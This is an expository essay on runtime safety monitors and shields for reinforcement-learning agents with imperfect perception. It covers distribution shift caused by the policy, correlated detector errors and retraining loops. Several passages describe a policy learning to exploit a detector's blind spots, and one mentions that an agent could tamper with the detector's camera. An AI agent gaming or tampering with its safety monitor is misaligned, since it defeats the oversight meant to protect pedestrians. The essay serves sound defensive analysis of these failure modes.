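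Keeping the rule's features from the agent can also make the rule impossible to learn. The proof of the paper's main theorem requires that L doesn't help predict what happens next once q, S and the action are known. This condition often fails, although De Giacomo and colleagues treat it as a consequence of how the automaton works. Take the rule "never enter a junction on red". Its automaton stays in the first state until the car breaks the rule, so q doesn't reveal the colour of the light. If the car's own features omit the colour too, the car can learn to stop at every light or at none, but not only at red ones. De Giacomo and colleagues do say that they don't guarantee strict compliance during or after training. VSRL avoids this difficulty because its policy sees the whole image.

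### The same detector on different roads

An independent detector still faces whatever situations the policy creates. Suppose a detector misses 0.4 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary light and 30 per cent in low sun, and 2 per cent of the pedestrians that a delivery car meets are in low sun. Overall, it misses about 1 per cent. The monitor slows the car whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, so the car makes better time on streets that face the sun. If the policy comes to prefer those streets until half the pedestrians are in low sun, the detector misses 15.2 per cent, although none of its weights has changed. (The author made up these numbers, which return below.)

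The second theorem of Hunt and colleagues states that if a learning algorithm would find the best policy without the monitor, it finds the best safe policy with it. But the proof defines "safe" by the monitor's verdict. If the detector overlooks an obstacle, the best policy that the monitor allows may lead straight through it, much as a policy exploits accidental errors in a world model. The agent could also tamper with what the detector's camera sees.

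*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses the term *control-based shift* for a change in how often the system is in each state. A new policy causes this shift but does not change the detector's error rate within a state. The paper therefore estimates a separate error rate for each state from labelled data, with a confidence interval around each. While the system runs, the shield tracks all the beliefs about the true state that these intervals allow. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under the least favourable belief.

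In the paper's worked example, an action is safe in the first of two states but not in the second. The probability of the first state starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector then returns an output that it gives 70 to 90 per cent of the time in the first state and 20 to 40 per cent of the time in the second. This raises the probability of the first state to between 0.54 and 0.87. A shield with a threshold of 0.6 still blocks the action, because the lower bound of 0.54 is below the threshold.

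In the paper's aircraft-taxiing test, which used error rates derived from real perception data, a learned controller with the new shield still failed in 25.5 per cent of 200 runs and ran out of permitted actions in 21.5 per cent. With a shield that used single estimates instead of intervals, it failed in 35.5 per cent and ran out of permitted actions in 15.5 per cent. The formal guarantee also weakens with every step. At a threshold of 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is at most 36 per cent.

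Separate error rates for each state help only if the states include whatever causes the errors. The taxiing states include the aircraft's position and heading, but not the light. If a policy began to operate more often in low sun, the error rate within each state would change, and the intervals would no longer apply.

### Two detectors that miss the same hazard

A second detector can help if the monitor blocks an action whenever either detector reports a hazard. A hazard then gets through only if both detectors miss it. This rule also produces more false alarms, since either detector can cause one.

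Suppose each detector misses 1 per cent of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If they miss exactly the same hazards, both miss 1 per cent and the second detector adds nothing. In general, for a miss rate p and a correlation ρ between the errors, both miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p):

| Relation between the errors | Both miss | Missed hazards per million |
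|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 100 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.505% | 5,050 |
| Identical | 1% | 10,000 |

The middle row is probably closest to ordinary practice. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes that it is hard to get the correlation below 0.5, even with separate training data and different network designs. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found correlated errors throughout the cases they studied, especially among models that share algorithms, training data or a foundation model.

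Programs written by people have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task.

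Hard scenes can make two detectors' errors correlated even if the detectors share nothing else. If both have the low-sun problem above, and their errors are independent within each kind of light, about 0.18 per cent of pedestrians go undetected by both, 18 times as many as full independence would give. If the policy then moves to the sunny streets, that share rises to 4.5 per cent. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner would work better than pairing it with a second camera, as long as low sun affects the scanner less.

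*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs learned perception with a verifiable safety layer that can use some of the learned outputs. For example, the layer can use lane detection to determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. The paper states explicitly that the safety proof carries over only if an independence condition of this kind holds. In its example, lane and obstacle detection don't use each other's outputs, but both use the same sensor inputs, so low sun could still cause errors in both.

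The policy in VSRL also receives the image, so it might avoid an obstacle that the detector misses. But it is an unreliable backup, because a policy trained behind a working guard has never hit anything. At most, it has learned that the guard sometimes replaces its proposed actions with random safe ones.

### Labels for the places the policy now goes

When the policy changes, the team can retrain the detector on the states the policy now visits. DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), provides the pattern. It repeatedly runs the current policy, records the states it reaches, asks an expert for the correct action in each, adds the answers to the earlier data and retrains the policy on all of it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this gives the learner examples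 of states that the original demonstrations never contained. For a detector, the expert would mark where the hazards are instead of choosing an action.

Suppose the delivery car now meets 1,000 pedestrians, half of them in low sun, and the detector misses 152. If training on labelled images from these streets cuts the miss rate in low sun from 30 to 3 per cent, the overall rate falls from 15.2 to 1.7 per cent. Streets with low sun lose most of their advantage for the policy, but it may then drift towards another weakness in the detector, so one round of training isn't enough. Keeping the old images in the training set helps the detector stay accurate in ordinary light.

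The choice of images to label matters as much as their number. A team that labels only the images in which the detector reported a pedestrian will find none of the 152. The team needs a random sample of all the car's images, perhaps with extra images on which another sensor disagreed with the detector. A program that flags unusual images can also help, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the inputs that trigger a model's errors are much harder to find when they resemble its normal data.

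The detector's training labels must come from outside the policy's objective, for instance from people, a simulator's true state or a separate distance sensor. Suppose the team saves money by labelling an image "clear" whenever the car drove on without a penalty. If the penalty depends on the detector's own reports, the images of all 152 missed pedestrians get the label "clear", and retraining makes the detector more confident in its mistakes.

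As with the red-light checkpoints, correct labels are not enough if the team then keeps whichever retrained detector blocks the fewest actions or lets the car earn the most reward. A team that wants fewer unnecessary stops should instead count false alarms and missed hazards separately, using the outside labels for both.

After each retraining, the team also has to re-estimate the error bound ε and each state's error rates from labelled images that the new detector hasn't trained on. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* proposes a similar loop for calibration. The first calibration data come from an agent that acts at random without a shield. The designer builds a shield from these data, runs the shielded agent to collect new data, recalibrates and repeats. The paper leaves open whether this loop would establish its intended safety guarantee.
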